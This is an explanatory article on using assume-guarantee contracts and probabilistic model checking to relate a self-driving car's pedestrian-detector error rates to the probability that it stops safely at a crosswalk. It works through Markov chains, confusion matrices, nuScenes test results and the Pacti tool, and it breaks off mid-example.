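# Assume-guarantee contracts with probabilistic model checking for evaluating autonomy stacks

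## Autonomy stacks, contracts and probabilistic model checking

Assume-guarantee contracts and probabilistic model checking are techniques from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves or computes whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Contracts specify what each part of a system may rely on and what it must deliver in return, while probabilistic model checking computes how likely the system is to meet a requirement. Together they let engineers calculate how likely a self-driving car or other robot is to behave safely when its object detector makes errors at a measured rate. Engineers can also start with a target probability of safe behaviour and work out what detector quality would achieve it.

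An autonomy stack is the chain of software modules that turns sensor data into a machine's actions. Perception finds and classifies objects in camera images or laser scans, planning chooses a manoeuvre, and control issues the steering and braking commands. "End-to-end" here means this whole chain, not a single neural network that maps pixels to steering angles. Engineers tend to build the modules by different methods. They train perception on data and judge it by its accuracy on a test set. For planning and control, they can use synthesis tools, which produce a controller together with a proof that it meets its requirement. But such a proof assumes perfect input from perception, as Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) point out in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*.

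### The crosswalk example

The example is deliberately small. A car drives along a road divided into numbered cells towards a crosswalk. If a pedestrian is waiting there, the car must stop in the cell just before it. If the crosswalk is empty or holds some other object, the car must not stop in that cell. It must not stop anywhere earlier on the road either. The scene is static, and the car is given the crosswalk's position. The only uncertainty is whether the crosswalk holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing.

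The car's state consists of its cell and its speed. In each time step the car advances by as many cells as its speed, and its speed can change by at most one unit. In each step, too, the detector reports one of the three classes, and the car follows the controller that belongs to the reported class:

- The pedestrian controller, which the researchers generated with a synthesis tool called TuLiP, brings the car to a halt in the right cell.
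- The object controller slows the car to speed 1 and then lets it roll on.
- The controller for an empty crosswalk speeds the car up to its maximum.

Each of these does its job if the report is right at every step. The designers assumed that it would be.

In the 2021 study, the crosswalk adjoins cell 57. A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 and slows by one unit per step covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells and stops in cell 56, with no room to spare. If the detector mistakes the pedestrian for another object in one of the first nine steps, the error is harmless because the object controller also brakes. In the tenth step, the same error leaves the car moving at speed 1 when it should have stopped. Mistaking the pedestrian for an empty crosswalk keeps the car from stopping in time, whichever step it happens in. Test-set accuracy weights all these errors equally and doesn't account for the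 car's speed or the controller that acts on the detector's output.

Tuning the detector so that it never misses a pedestrian does not help either. It then reports pedestrians who are not there, and the car stops at an empty crosswalk, which the requirements also forbid. Badithela and colleagues found that neither extreme of tuning could satisfy all the requirements at once.

People rarely manage to write a formal requirement for perception alone. Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* explains that, even for handwritten digits, it is hard to specify formally which images should count as which digit. "Stop for a waiting pedestrian" is easy to state, but it is a requirement on the car. The work is in relating requirements on the car to requirements on perception, and contracts keep track of how they relate.

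### Contracts, implementation and refinement

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G) that requires a component to satisfy the guarantee G whenever its environment satisfies the assumption A. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), the preprint that introduced a software tool of that name, defines this formally using sets. A behaviour is one possible history of all the system's variables. A, G and the component M are all sets of behaviours, with M containing those the component can show. M implements the contract if, in every environment that satisfies A, all the behaviours that M and the environment can produce together are in G. Equivalently, every behaviour of M is in G or outside A.

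For example, a courier firm's contract might guarantee delivery within 2 days, on the assumption that the parcel weighs at most 20 kg. A firm that delivers every such parcel overnight implements the contract. So does a firm that delivers every such parcel in two days and discards all heavier ones, because the contract imposes no requirements when its assumption doesn't hold.

Refinement compares two contracts. A contract (A, G) refines another, (A′, G′), if it assumes no more and, under the other's assumptions, guarantees no less. Incer and colleagues prove that two checks suffice:

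- A′ ⊆ A
- G ∩ A′ ⊆ G′ ∩ A′

Against the courier contract above, three competing offers come out as follows.

| Offer | Does it refine "up to 20 kg, at most 2 days"? |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 kg, at most 1 day | Yes: it accepts more parcels and delivers faster |
| Up to 10 kg, at most 1 day | No: a 15 kg parcel has no cover |
| Up to 30 kg, one day for every 10 kg or part of it | Yes, although a 30 kg parcel takes 3 days |

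In the last row, the slow delivery of a 30 kg parcel does not count against the offer, because the original contract never covered such a parcel.

Refinement lets separate teams build the parts of a system. If the contracts of the parts, taken together, refine the contract of the whole, the teams know in advance that the assembled system will meet its requirement. Contract algebra also has operations that compute the contract of an assembled system (composition), combine several contracts for one component (merging) and find the contract of a missing part (quotient). In Pacti, a contract also lists its input and output variables. Assumptions may contain only inputs, while guarantees may contain both. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) explains that the constraints must be linear inequalities, such as "weight ≤ 20, days ≤ 2".

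The natural contract for the pedestrian controller assumes that every report is correct and guarantees that the car stops where it should. One wrong report violates the assumption for the whole run. The car may still stop, as it does after a harmless early error, but the contract no longer guarantees it. The contract also does not distinguish a detector that errs once in ten thousand reports from one that errs half the time, since both violate the assumption and telling them apart requires probabilities.

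### Reading a requirement in temporal logic

A requirement must be written in a form that a program can check before anyone can compute the probability that it holds. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements over time. The crosswalk study uses linear temporal logic, which starts from statements that are true or false at a single moment and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". It adds the operators always (□), eventually (◇), next (○) and until (U) to describe the course of a run. A run satisfies □p if p is true at every step.

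With three abbreviations, the pedestrian requirement of the 2021 study becomes short. Let *ped* mean that a pedestrian is at the crosswalk, *reached* that the car is in the stopping cell or any later cell, and *standing* that the car is in the stopping cell at speed 0. The requirement is then

□ ( (*ped* and *reached*) → *standing* )

The "if … then" part is false only when a pedestrian is there and the car has reached or passed the stopping cell but is not standing in it. The □ in front rules this out at every step. A car that has not yet reached the stopping cell meets the condition trivially. With a pedestrian there, a car breaks the condition if it rolls through the stopping cell at speed 1 or jumps from cell 55 to cell 58 at speed 3, because a car in cell 58 counts as having reached the stopping cell.

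The formula permits a car to stop in cell 20 and wait there forever, so the study has a separate requirement against stopping early. A car that never stops early advances by at least one cell per step, so it must eventually reach the stopping cell, where the pedestrian requirement applies.

Small changes in a requirement's wording can change which behaviors satisfy it. The version of the pedestrian requirement in Badithela's chapter checks only the stopping cell, cell 56. Read literally, the requirement is satisfied by the car that jumps over this cell at speed 3, because the car never occupies it. A model checker computes the probability of the formula as written, even if its writer intended something else.

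### Markov chains and the satisfaction probability

A Markov chain is a model that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A modeller specifies one by giving the states, the probability of each possible step (the probabilities of all steps out of a state add up to 1), where the chain starts, and which basic statements are true in each state.

For the crosswalk, Badithela and colleagues fix the true class of the occupant, say a pedestrian, and build a Markov chain whose states are the car's cells and speeds. The controllers are deterministic, and the only randomness is in the detector's reports, so the probability of a transition is the total probability of all reports that make the car move that way. These probabilities come from the detector's confusion matrix, a table of how often it reports each class for each true class. The probability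 of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the satisfaction probability is the total probability of all runs that meet the requirement.

In a two-step example that can be worked out by hand, the car is in cell 53 at speed 2 and has to stop in cell 56. If it brakes in both steps, it advances 2 cells and then 1, and stops there. Suppose the detector reports the pedestrian correctly with probability 0.9 in each step, and the run counts as safe if the car stops in the right cell. If every wrong report is "empty", both reports have to be right, so the satisfaction probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If every wrong report is "object", only the second report has to be right, so the probability is 0.9. The detection rate for pedestrians (the share of pedestrians the detector reports as pedestrians) is 90 per cent in both cases.

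When some probabilities are unknown, a modeller can use a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with added choices whose probabilities are not given. Results are then stated for the best or the worst choice. For example, if no one knows how often a pedestrian is in the crosswalk, the modeller can leave the occupant as a choice, and the worst-case result is the lowest of the three satisfaction probabilities. Choices can also recur at every step. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a survey by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), mentions the order in which concurrent processes act and the moves of an attacker on a secure system. Badithela and colleagues did not need a Markov decision process because they computed a separate result for each occupant. Anyone who knows the frequencies of the three classes can combine those results into a weighted average.

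### What the model checkers do

Probabilistic model checking numerically computes the probability that such a model satisfies a temporal-logic requirement. PRISM and Storm are two widely used programs for this; the 2021 crosswalk study used Storm. The user supplies a description of the model and a requirement, and the program returns a probability, or a yes or no if the user asked whether the probability meets a given bound. For a Markov decision process, it returns the best or worst value and can also return the strategy that attains it, which roboticists use to generate controllers. Example questions from Kwiatkowska and colleagues include whether the probability of a server taking more than one second to respond is at most 0.02, and how a robot can maximise its chance of inspecting three sensors while avoiding a hazard.

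For a Markov chain, probabilistic model checking involves solving a system of linear equations. The probability of eventually reaching a goal from a given state is the average of the probabilities from its successor states, weighted by how likely each step is. More complicated temporal formulas reduce to the same problem on a larger chain. The difficulty is the size of the models. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than ten billion states. The analysis was feasible because the protocol's structure is very regular.

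Statistical model checking estimates the same probability by simulating many runs and reporting the share that meet the requirement, with a stated confidence. The number of runs needed depends on the precision wanted, not on the number of states. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate any satisfaction probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the method works best for models without open choices and for requirements over a limited time. It is less suited to very rare failures. Badithela's chapter puts the safety levels that people often expect in such applications at 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹, and an error margin of 0.01 is too large to check them. Sources also differ in what they call the method. For the crosswalk study with contracts, the Pacti preprint uses the term "probabilistic model checking", while Badithela's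 chapter refers to statistical model-checking tools.

Verification can therefore give two kinds of guarantee. An absolute guarantee means that every run the assumptions permit is safe. For example, *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* automatically derives the weakest condition on a neural network's sequence of outputs that guarantees the safety of the surrounding aircraft system. A probabilistic guarantee means that a run is safe with probability at least p, provided that the probabilities in the model are right. For the crosswalk, an absolute guarantee would require that the detector never produce a harmful sequence of reports, while a probabilistic guarantee would require only that such sequences be rare enough.

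### How the two lines of work met

Contract-based design began as a method for modular software and later spread to cyber-physical systems, machines in which software governs physical processes (*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) sketches this history). In a March 2023 preprint, Incer and colleagues wrote that it had been proposed for cyber-physical systems about fifteen years earlier. Software tools developed more slowly than the theory. Tools such as OCRA and AGREE could check whether one contract refined another, but gave little help in computing the contract of an assembled system or of a missing part. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) observes that people find contracts intuitive to write but often find the algebraic operations on them much harder to compute. Pacti automates several of these operations.

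The first algorithms for probabilistic verification date from the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove that randomised algorithms were correct, which is hard to do by hand when several processes run at once. Researchers later applied the method to communication networks, security protocols and biological processes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the field has moved noticeably in recent years towards synthesising controllers, especially for robots, whose sensors are unreliable and whose surroundings change. Researchers had used Markov chains to analyse robots with faulty perception before the 2021 crosswalk study, but according to Badithela's chapter, their algorithms assumed that the sensor's error probabilities were known. The crosswalk study derived these probabilities from the detector's test results.

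The Pacti preprint combined the two lines of work in a case study headed "Evaluating the end-to-end autonomy stack". The stack consists of the detector and the three crosswalk controllers. Incer and colleagues used Markov chains to determine how the probability of correct behaviour depends on the detection rate, expressed the result as contracts for the controllers, and used Pacti to compute the contract the detector must meet. The journal version, by Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2024), appeared in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems*.

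The crosswalk study combines contracts with probabilistic model checking only in a limited way. Its contracts are still true-or-false statements. They treat a probability as one more variable and bound it from below with a linear inequality, much as the courier's contract bounds the number of days from above. Hampus and Nyberg note in *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* that contract research has mostly left probability out, even though real systems suffer random hardware failures, communication delays and sensor readings of objects that do not exist.

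## From perception test results to the probability of safe behaviour

Testing a detector produces counts of how many pedestrians it reported as pedestrians, how many it reported as other objects, and how many it missed. Badithela and colleagues convert these counts into rates and use the rates to calculate how likely the car is to make each possible move. They then assemble the moves into a Markov chain and give the chain to a model checker. They treat the detector's neural network as a black box, so the procedure works for any detector tested on labelled data.

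### From counts to rates

The confusion matrix has one column for each true class and one row for each reported class. Dividing each count by its column total normalises the matrix. Badithela's 2024 thesis chapter, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, provides real counts for an example. Its test data contained 2,907 pedestrians within 10 metres of the vehicle. The detector reported 1,849 of them as pedestrians and 56 as other objects, and it missed the remaining 1,002. Dividing by 2,907 gives rates of 0.64, 0.02 and 0.34. The matrix records a missed pedestrian as "empty", so the three rates add up to 1.

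Each Markov chain assumes a fixed true class, so it requires the column rates, which describe what the detector does when, for example, a pedestrian is present. Dividing by row totals would give the share of pedestrian reports that are correct. Unlike the column rates, this share depends on how many pedestrians the test set contains.

For its simulations, the 2021 study used the following matrix, already normalised:

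| Reported class | Pedestrian there | Object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

### From rates to moves

Let M(y, x) be the rate at which the detector reports y when the truth is x. Several reports may make the controller move the car in the same way, so the probability of moving from state s₁ to state s₂ is a sum:

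Pr(s₁, s₂) = Σ M(y, x), taken over all reports y that make the controller move the car from s₁ to s₂

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting and the car is in cell 41 at speed 5. It needs 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 cells to stop, which brings it exactly to the stopping cell, cell 56. The reports "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down to speed 4, which therefore happens with probability 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15. The report "empty" makes it speed up, with probability 3/15. In cell 55 at speed 1, each report has a different effect. "Pedestrian" stops the car in cell 56, "object" keeps it at speed 1 and "empty" raises its speed to 2. Only stopping is safe, and it has probability 10/15.

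To build the chain, the algorithm loops over every state of the car and every possible report. For each pair, it looks up the controller's reaction and adds the rate of that report to the probability of the corresponding move. The work grows in proportion to the number of classes. If the controller itself acts at random, the algorithm multiplies the rate by the probability of each possible reaction before adding it.

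Badithela and colleagues prove that the probability computed on this chain equals the car's satisfaction probability as they define it. The proof is short because the chain copies the move probabilities from the definition and wrong reports are the only source of randomness. It shows that the chain correctly represents the confusion matrix and the controller, but not that the confusion matrix accurately describes how perception errs on the road. For instance, multiplying rates along a run is correct only if errors in successive frames are independent, and the rates themselves are estimates from a limited test set.

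### A chain small enough to solve by hand

The following example does not come from the crosswalk studies. A car takes three frames of a waiting pedestrian and stops only if the detector recognises the pedestrian in at least two of them. The frames are independent, and the detection rate is p.

The chain's states have to record how many frames the car has taken and how many recognitions it has had, because a Markov chain has no other memory. (In the crosswalk model, the car's cell and speed carry the effects of earlier reports in the same way.) The probability of stopping is easiest to compute backwards, starting from the states where one frame remains:

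| State | Probability of stopping | p = 0.9 | p = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frames taken, one recognition | p | 0.900 | 0.640 |
| One frame taken, one recognition | p + (1 − p)p | 0.990 | 0.870 |
| One frame taken, no recognition | p² | 0.810 | 0.410 |
| Start | 3p² − 2p³ | 0.972 | 0.705 |

Each entry is the average of the entries for the possible next states, weighted by p and 1 − p. For p = 0.9, the last row is 0.9 × 0.990 + 0.1 × 0.810 = 0.972. A model checker solves the same kind of equations for chains with thousands or millions of states.

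Requiring two recognitions out of three cuts a good detector's failure rate from 10 per cent to under 3 per cent. For a detector with a recognition rate of 0.64, about what Badithela measured close to the car, it raises the probability of stopping only to 0.70. Below a recognition rate of 0.5, it makes stopping less likely.

The rule also affects how often the car stops needlessly. If a detector mistakes an object for a pedestrian in 2 frames out of 15, the car stops for the object with probability 0.05. If the car instead stopped after a single recognition, a detector with a recognition rate of 0.64 would make it stop for a pedestrian with probability 0.95, but the same rate of mistakes would make it stop for the object with probability 0.35.

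### What the model checker returned in 2021

The 2021 model has 65 road cells. Badithela and colleagues built and checked a chain for each combination of true class, initial speed and maximum speed.

The car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10, with no room to spare, needs nine harmless reports and then a correct one. The matrix above gives this sequence a probability of (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. The paper prints this product as 0.895, which must be a misplaced decimal point, since the product cannot exceed its last factor, 0.67.

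A car with a maximum speed of 1 can stop in a single step, so only its last report before the stopping cell matters. If an object is at the crosswalk, the car correctly keeps going unless that report is "pedestrian", so the satisfaction probability is 13/15, or 0.87. For a waiting pedestrian, the same reasoning gives 10/15, or 0.67.

Between these two cases, a higher maximum speed makes the car less likely to stop for a pedestrian and more likely to pass an object or an empty crosswalk as it should. Both effects occur because a faster car is harder to stop. The maximum speed matters less for a car that starts slowly. At an initial speed of 1, the probability of stopping for a pedestrian is the same for every maximum speed from 3 upwards, because the car rarely gets the run of "empty" reports it would need to get fast.

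The same detector, with the same confusion matrix, can therefore give the car either a 67 per cent or a 9 per cent chance of stopping correctly, so no score computed from the matrix alone could distinguish the two cases.

### Why higher recall need not make the car safer

Recall is another name for the detection rate, and precision is the share of pedestrian reports that are correct. A designer can usually trade one for the other by changing how confident the detector must be before it reports a pedestrian. Designers of safety-critical systems tend to favour recall because they consider a missed pedestrian the worst error.

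To test this habit, Badithela and colleagues generated a confusion matrix from each of several pairs of precision p and recall r. In the pedestrian column, a correct report has probability r, and the two wrong reports split the rest equally. For the other two columns, they set FP = r(1/p − 1) and gave a false pedestrian report probability FP/2 in each. They divided the rest of each column four to one between the correct class and the other wrong one. They describe this as one of many matrices that would fit a given pair.

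At a maximum speed of 5, the pairs with higher recall and lower precision made the car more likely to stop, whether or not there was a pedestrian.

The slow car, which acts on one report, shows the size of the effect. The numbers are again illustrative and use the study's formula. With precision and recall both at 0.9, the car stops for a pedestrian with probability 0.90 and correctly passes an object with probability 0.95. If the designer raises recall to 0.99 and precision falls to 0.6, these probabilities become 0.99 and 0.67. If one approach in ten involves a pedestrian, the share of approaches the car handles correctly drops from about 94 per cent to 70 per cent.

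Whether this makes the car less safe depends on how bad a needless stop is. The requirements count it as a violation like any other, but many people would rather have a car that stops too often than one that sometimes fails to stop. The method can accommodate that preference because it returns a separate probability for each true class, so a designer can require a higher probability for one class than for another. Under this method, recall can't be treated as a measure of safety without also considering the needless stops that higher recall can cause.

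An object at the crosswalk caused more needless stops than an empty crosswalk because of how the controllers set the car's speed. A car that has slowed down for an object takes more steps to reach the crosswalk, so it receives more reports, and a few false ones are enough to stop it. When the crosswalk is empty, the controller keeps the speed up, and an isolated false report has little effect. An engineer could not predict this difference by looking only at the detector.

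Other researchers have tried to make perception scores reflect safety without modelling the controller. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a joint score for object and lane detection that combines a classification of how critical each object is with models of real-world severity. This score is more informative about safety than plain accuracy, but the paper states that it cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety because it covers only offline evaluation of lanes and objects.

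### Three refinements of the matrix

An ordinary confusion matrix gives every object in the test set equal weight, regardless of its distance or whether it is alone or in a group. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, proposed two changes, and the 2024 chapter added a third.

One change is to make a separate matrix for each band of distance, for example 10 metres wide. When the algorithm computes the moves from a given state, it uses the matrix for the band the object is in, so the error rates change as the car approaches the crosswalk. The construction assumes that objects in only one band influence any given move, although the researchers note that they could extend it to several.

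The other 2023 change replaces the matrix's class labels with propositions. Suppose three people are waiting at a crosswalk and the detector finds one of them. An ordinary class-labelled matrix records one success and two misses. The planner would still have stopped, because its decision depends only on whether there is a pedestrian. A proposition-labelled matrix records whether the detector got the relevant statements right, here "there is a pedestrian" and "there is an object". These two statements give four labels: neither, pedestrian only, object only, and both.

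The right propositions depend on the planner. If the planner reacts differently to cars, bicycles and cones, each needs its own proposition. Each added proposition doubles the number of labels, so four propositions give 16 labels, some of which will be rare in any test set.

The class-labelled matrix is too strict because it counts misses that would not have changed what the car did. The proposition-labelled matrix is too lenient when it covers a whole distance band, because a laser scanner detects objects in all directions and the band is a ring around the car. If the perception system detects a pedestrian behind the car but misses one at the crosswalk, "there is a pedestrian" is still true and the matrix records a success, even though the car would drive on.

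The 2024 refinement therefore divides each ring into patches with an arc length of 2.5 metres, about the width of a car, and evaluates the propositions separately in each patch. The principle is to group objects as the planner does. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* suggests that grouping by distance alone may be enough for a robot that drives only forward and has only forward-facing cameras.

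Even when measured over patches, the detection rate may be too high for a lone pedestrian at the crosswalk, which is the case the car model describes. A patch may contain several pedestrians, and finding any one of them counts as a detection, so the rate will be too high if groups are easier to find than individuals.

### Tests on nuScenes

nuScenes is a public dataset of urban driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, in which annotators marked the objects twice per second. Badithela and her colleagues merged its 23 classes into two. Everyone whom the annotators labelled as human became a pedestrian, while vehicles and other obstacles became objects.

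In their first test, in 2023, Badithela and colleagues used YOLOv3, a camera-based detector, on the front-camera images of 85 scenes. The detector, which its developers had trained on a different dataset, found only 31 of the 152 pedestrians within 10 metres, a detection rate of 0.20. The researchers reported a satisfaction probability of about 20 per cent for a car with a maximum speed of 1, and lower values for faster cars. Using a separate matrix for each distance band roughly doubled the satisfaction probability at low speeds. The pooled matrix had mixed nearby pedestrians, whose detection decides whether a slow car stops, with distant ones, which the detector missed more often.

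For the 2024 test they chose PointPillars, a detector that works on laser scans, in a freely available pre-trained version. They ran it on the 6,019 samples of the nuScenes validation split and compared its detections with the annotations by position and orientation, seen from above. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* lists the counts, from which the totals and detection rates below follow:

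| Distance | Pedestrians | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as object | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 2,907 | 1,849 | 56 | 1,002 | 0.64 |
| 11–20 m | 8,222 | 5,443 | 45 | 2,734 | 0.66 |
| 21–30 m | 6,887 | 4,290 | 191 | 2,406 | 0.62 |
| 31–40 m | 5,484 | 3,302 | 358 | 1,824 | 0.60 |

Splitting this matrix into distance bands makes little difference to the results for pedestrians, because their detection rate hardly changes with distance. It matters more for objects, whose detection rate falls from 0.90 within 10 metres to 0.62 between 41 and 50 metres.

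Of the 8,616 errors PointPillars made on pedestrians, 7,966 (92 per cent) were cases where it missed the person entirely. These are the worse errors for the crosswalk car because they make it speed up.

Labelling by propositions changes the detection rates less than one might expect. The next table compares the rates under the three ways of counting. For the two proposition-labelled matrices, it shows how often the detector reported "pedestrian only" when that was correct.

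| Distance | Class labels | Propositions, whole band | Propositions, car-width patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 11–20 m | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 21–30 m | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 31–40 m | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Counting by whole bands adds about eight percentage points close to the car. Most of this gain disappears with the car-width patches, which suggests that the gain came largely from detections in the wrong direction. The chapter plots satisfaction probability curves for maximum speeds from 1 to 6. For a waiting pedestrian, the curves are highest with the whole-band propositions, lowest with the class labels, and in between with the patches.

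The chapter describes the probabilities as relatively low, and they can be roughly estimated from the detection rates. At a maximum speed of 1, the last report alone determines whether the car stops, so the satisfaction probability should equal the detection rate in the nearest band. The two matched for YOLOv3, at about 20 per cent. For PointPillars, the estimated satisfaction probability is 0.64 with class labels, 0.72 with whole-band propositions and 0.65 with patches.

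A faster car is much less likely to stop safely if it has no room to spare. With the controllers of the 2021 study, a car at speed 6 that needs all of the remaining 21 metres to stop receives six reports, at 22, 16, 11, 7, 4 and 2 metres from the crosswalk. The first five must be "pedestrian" or "object" and the last must be "pedestrian". Using the class-labelled rates for the three nearest bands, the probability that all six reports meet these conditions is about 0.08. This figure applies only to the tightest case, because a car with more road ahead can recover from some of its errors.

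PointPillars rarely made the opposite mistake. Within 10 metres, it reported only 11 of 6,329 objects as pedestrians, so the slow car would almost never stop for an object. But the detector also reported 2,488 pedestrians where the annotators had marked nothing. The chapter excludes these detections as irrelevant to the evaluation and plots nuScenes results only for a pedestrian and an object, so it doesn't estimate how often the car would brake at an empty crosswalk.

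These results date from 2024 and describe one pre-trained model that used one kind of sensor. They demonstrate the method but don't show how good detectors are now. According to the chapter, the best models typically combine several sensors.

To see what a better detector would achieve, the researchers generated random confusion matrices with a chosen detection rate for pedestrians, using 50 matrices for each rate in 2023 and 20 in 2024. The satisfaction probability came close to 1 only when the detection rate was above 99 per cent. It also varied among matrices with the same rate, because detectors with the same rate can make different errors. A requirement on the detection rate alone must therefore allow for the worst plausible mix of errors, and the crosswalk contracts later use bounds derived this way.

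### Later work and the code

The group has since extended this work in *Task-Relevant Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, published in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems*. The paper generalises the confusion matrix to a formal "model of detection error" and covers regular safety requirements, a class of temporal-logic requirements whose violations a finite automaton can recognise after finitely many steps. Its abstract again describes the car and pedestrian example, with a PointPillars model on nuScenes, so the demonstration does not use a newer type of detector.

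According to the abstract, the researchers also validated the probabilities in simulation. If the simulator draws detection errors from the confusion matrix, agreement between the simulated and computed probabilities confirms that the Markov chain and the model checker give the right result for that matrix. The simulator would have to run the actual detector on simulated sensor data to also reveal whether the matrix describes the detector's errors poorly.

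Readers can repeat the calculation with Iowa State Autonomous Systems Lab's *TRELPy*, a Python toolbox by Badithela, Srivastav, Wongpiromsarn and Murray. It runs a pre-trained detector on a dataset, builds the class-labelled and proposition-labelled matrices, groups objects by distance or direction, and computes the satisfaction probabilities. It requires TuLiP and Storm, among other programs. A tutorial works through the PointPillars example using downloaded detection results, so readers do not need to run the detector. The toolbox is still a research prototype. Its documentation describes the ready-made container as unfinished, and the container can analyse existing detections but not produce new ones.

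### What the car model leaves out

The model assumes a static scene, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who arrives late, walks away or steps into the road. A planner in traffic also has to predict what people will do next, and the confusion matrix doesn't measure prediction errors. For future work, the researchers propose handling changing surroundings by having the car maintain a belief about which of several Markov chains describes them, updated with each detection.

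Another assumption is that localisation is perfect, so the car can always tell whether a detected object is on the crosswalk. If a detector recognises a pedestrian but places her two metres to the side, on the pavement, the detection still counts as correct in the model if it matches the annotation closely enough. Given that position, a real planner might not stop the car.

The model also omits tracking, the software that follows an object from frame to frame. The modelled controller relies only on the latest report, so if the detector finds a pedestrian in five frames and misses her in the sixth, the controller acts as if she were not there. Most real stacks would keep her in memory. According to the chapter, results should improve once the analysis includes tracking. This is reasonable for isolated misses, but the two-of-three example suggests some caution for a detector that misses a third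 of all pedestrians. Tracking can also make a false detection last for several frames, which can bring the car to a stop when a single false report would not have.

Finally, the nuScenes counts contain no pedestrians beyond 40 metres, so this test cannot provide all the detection rates needed for a car that has to start braking farther away than that. In the 2021 model, the car that starts at speed 10 is 56 cells from the crosswalk. At the 2024 chapter's scale of one metre per cell, its first two reports would fall outside the measured range.

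## Deriving a perception requirement from a system requirement

The calculation so far starts with a given detector and finds the probability that the car behaves safely. A team that has yet to choose or train a detector may have the controllers and know how safe the car should be, but still need to know what detection rates to require. It could try different confusion matrices until the model checker returned a high enough probability. In the crosswalk study, Incer and colleagues instead use contract algebra to solve for the rates.

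### Composition, merging and quotient

Each of these operations takes two contracts, C = (A, G) and C′ = (A′, G′), and returns a new one. In the formulas, ¬A stands for all behaviours outside A.

| Operation | Assumption of the result | Guarantee of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Composition, C ∥ C′ | (A ∩ A′) ∪ (A ∩ ¬G) ∪ (A′ ∩ ¬G′) | (G ∪ ¬A) ∩ (G′ ∪ ¬A′) |
| Merging, C • C′ | A ∩ A′ | (G ∩ G′) ∪ ¬A ∪ ¬A′ |
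| Quotient, C / C′ | A ∩ (¬A′ ∪ G′) | (A′ ∩ G) ∪ ¬A ∪ (A′ ∩ ¬G′) |

Suppose a mail-order shop has a warehouse and a courier. The warehouse accepts orders of up to 18 kg and guarantees to hand the courier a parcel of at most 20 kg within 3 days. The courier accepts parcels of up to 20 kg and guarantees to deliver them within 2 days of the handover.

Composition gives the contract of the two parts working together, which is that orders of up to 18 kg arrive within 5 days. In the formula, G ∪ ¬A means that a part satisfies its contract, because either its guarantee holds or its assumption has failed. The composed guarantee is that both parts satisfy their contracts. The composed assumption includes A ∩ A′, where both assumptions hold, and two other terms for the cases in which a part violates its contract. A correct part never does this, so these terms widen the assumption without any drawback.

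Merging combines contracts that describe different aspects of one component. Suppose the courier also guarantees a price of at most 10 euros for any parcel sent within the country. The merged contract covers domestic parcels of up to 20 kg and guarantees both the delivery time and the price. Both assumptions must hold before either guarantee applies, so a domestic parcel of 25 kg loses the price guarantee too. Another operation, conjunction, would keep the price guarantee for that parcel, because the assumption of the combined contract is A ∪ A′ and each guarantee applies whenever its own assumption holds.

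The quotient is the contract that a missing part must meet. Suppose the shop wants to guarantee delivery within 5 days for orders of up to 18 kg, and it has hired the courier but has no warehouse yet. The warehouse must then hand over a parcel of at most 20 kg within 3 days. It has 3 days because the courier may take up to 2 of the shop's 5. The weight limit is the courier's assumption, which the warehouse now has to secure. The term A′ ∩ G in the formula contains both limits. Under the other terms of the guarantee, the warehouse still meets its contract if the order was too heavy to begin with, or if the courier received an acceptable parcel and delivered it late.

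Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, in *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, describe the quotient as the least stringent specification for a missing part that completes the design. A contract for that part is sufficient if and only if it refines the quotient. They derived a closed formula for the quotient, which the field had lacked, and suggest that, among other uses, it could help manufacturers specify parts for their suppliers.

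### How Pacti keeps the results usable

The formulas are exact, but their results are hard to read and grow longer with every operation. The results can also include internal details. In the shop example, the composed assumption includes the parcel's weight at handover, which a customer placing an order does not know.

Pacti writes every contract as a list of requirements that must all hold, much like a component's datasheet. A contract may mention only the inputs and outputs of the component it describes. The exact result of an operation on contracts rarely has this form, so Pacti replaces it with a nearby contract that does.

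The replacement has to err in the safe direction, which depends on the operation. The exact composition is the strictest contract that the assembled system is sure to meet. The system also meets any looser contract, so Pacti may relax the result. The exact quotient is the loosest contract that completes the design. Any stricter contract also completes it, so Pacti may tighten the result. Incer and colleagues prove a theorem for each case that establishes which changes are safe.

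Linear inequalities make these changes easy to compute. Standard methods can eliminate a variable from a set of linear inequalities and remove redundant inequalities. Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can check whether one set implies another.

The preprint demonstrates composition on two buffers in series. The first takes an input i and produces o. It assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ i. The second takes o and produces o′. It assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ o. Pacti composes them as follows:

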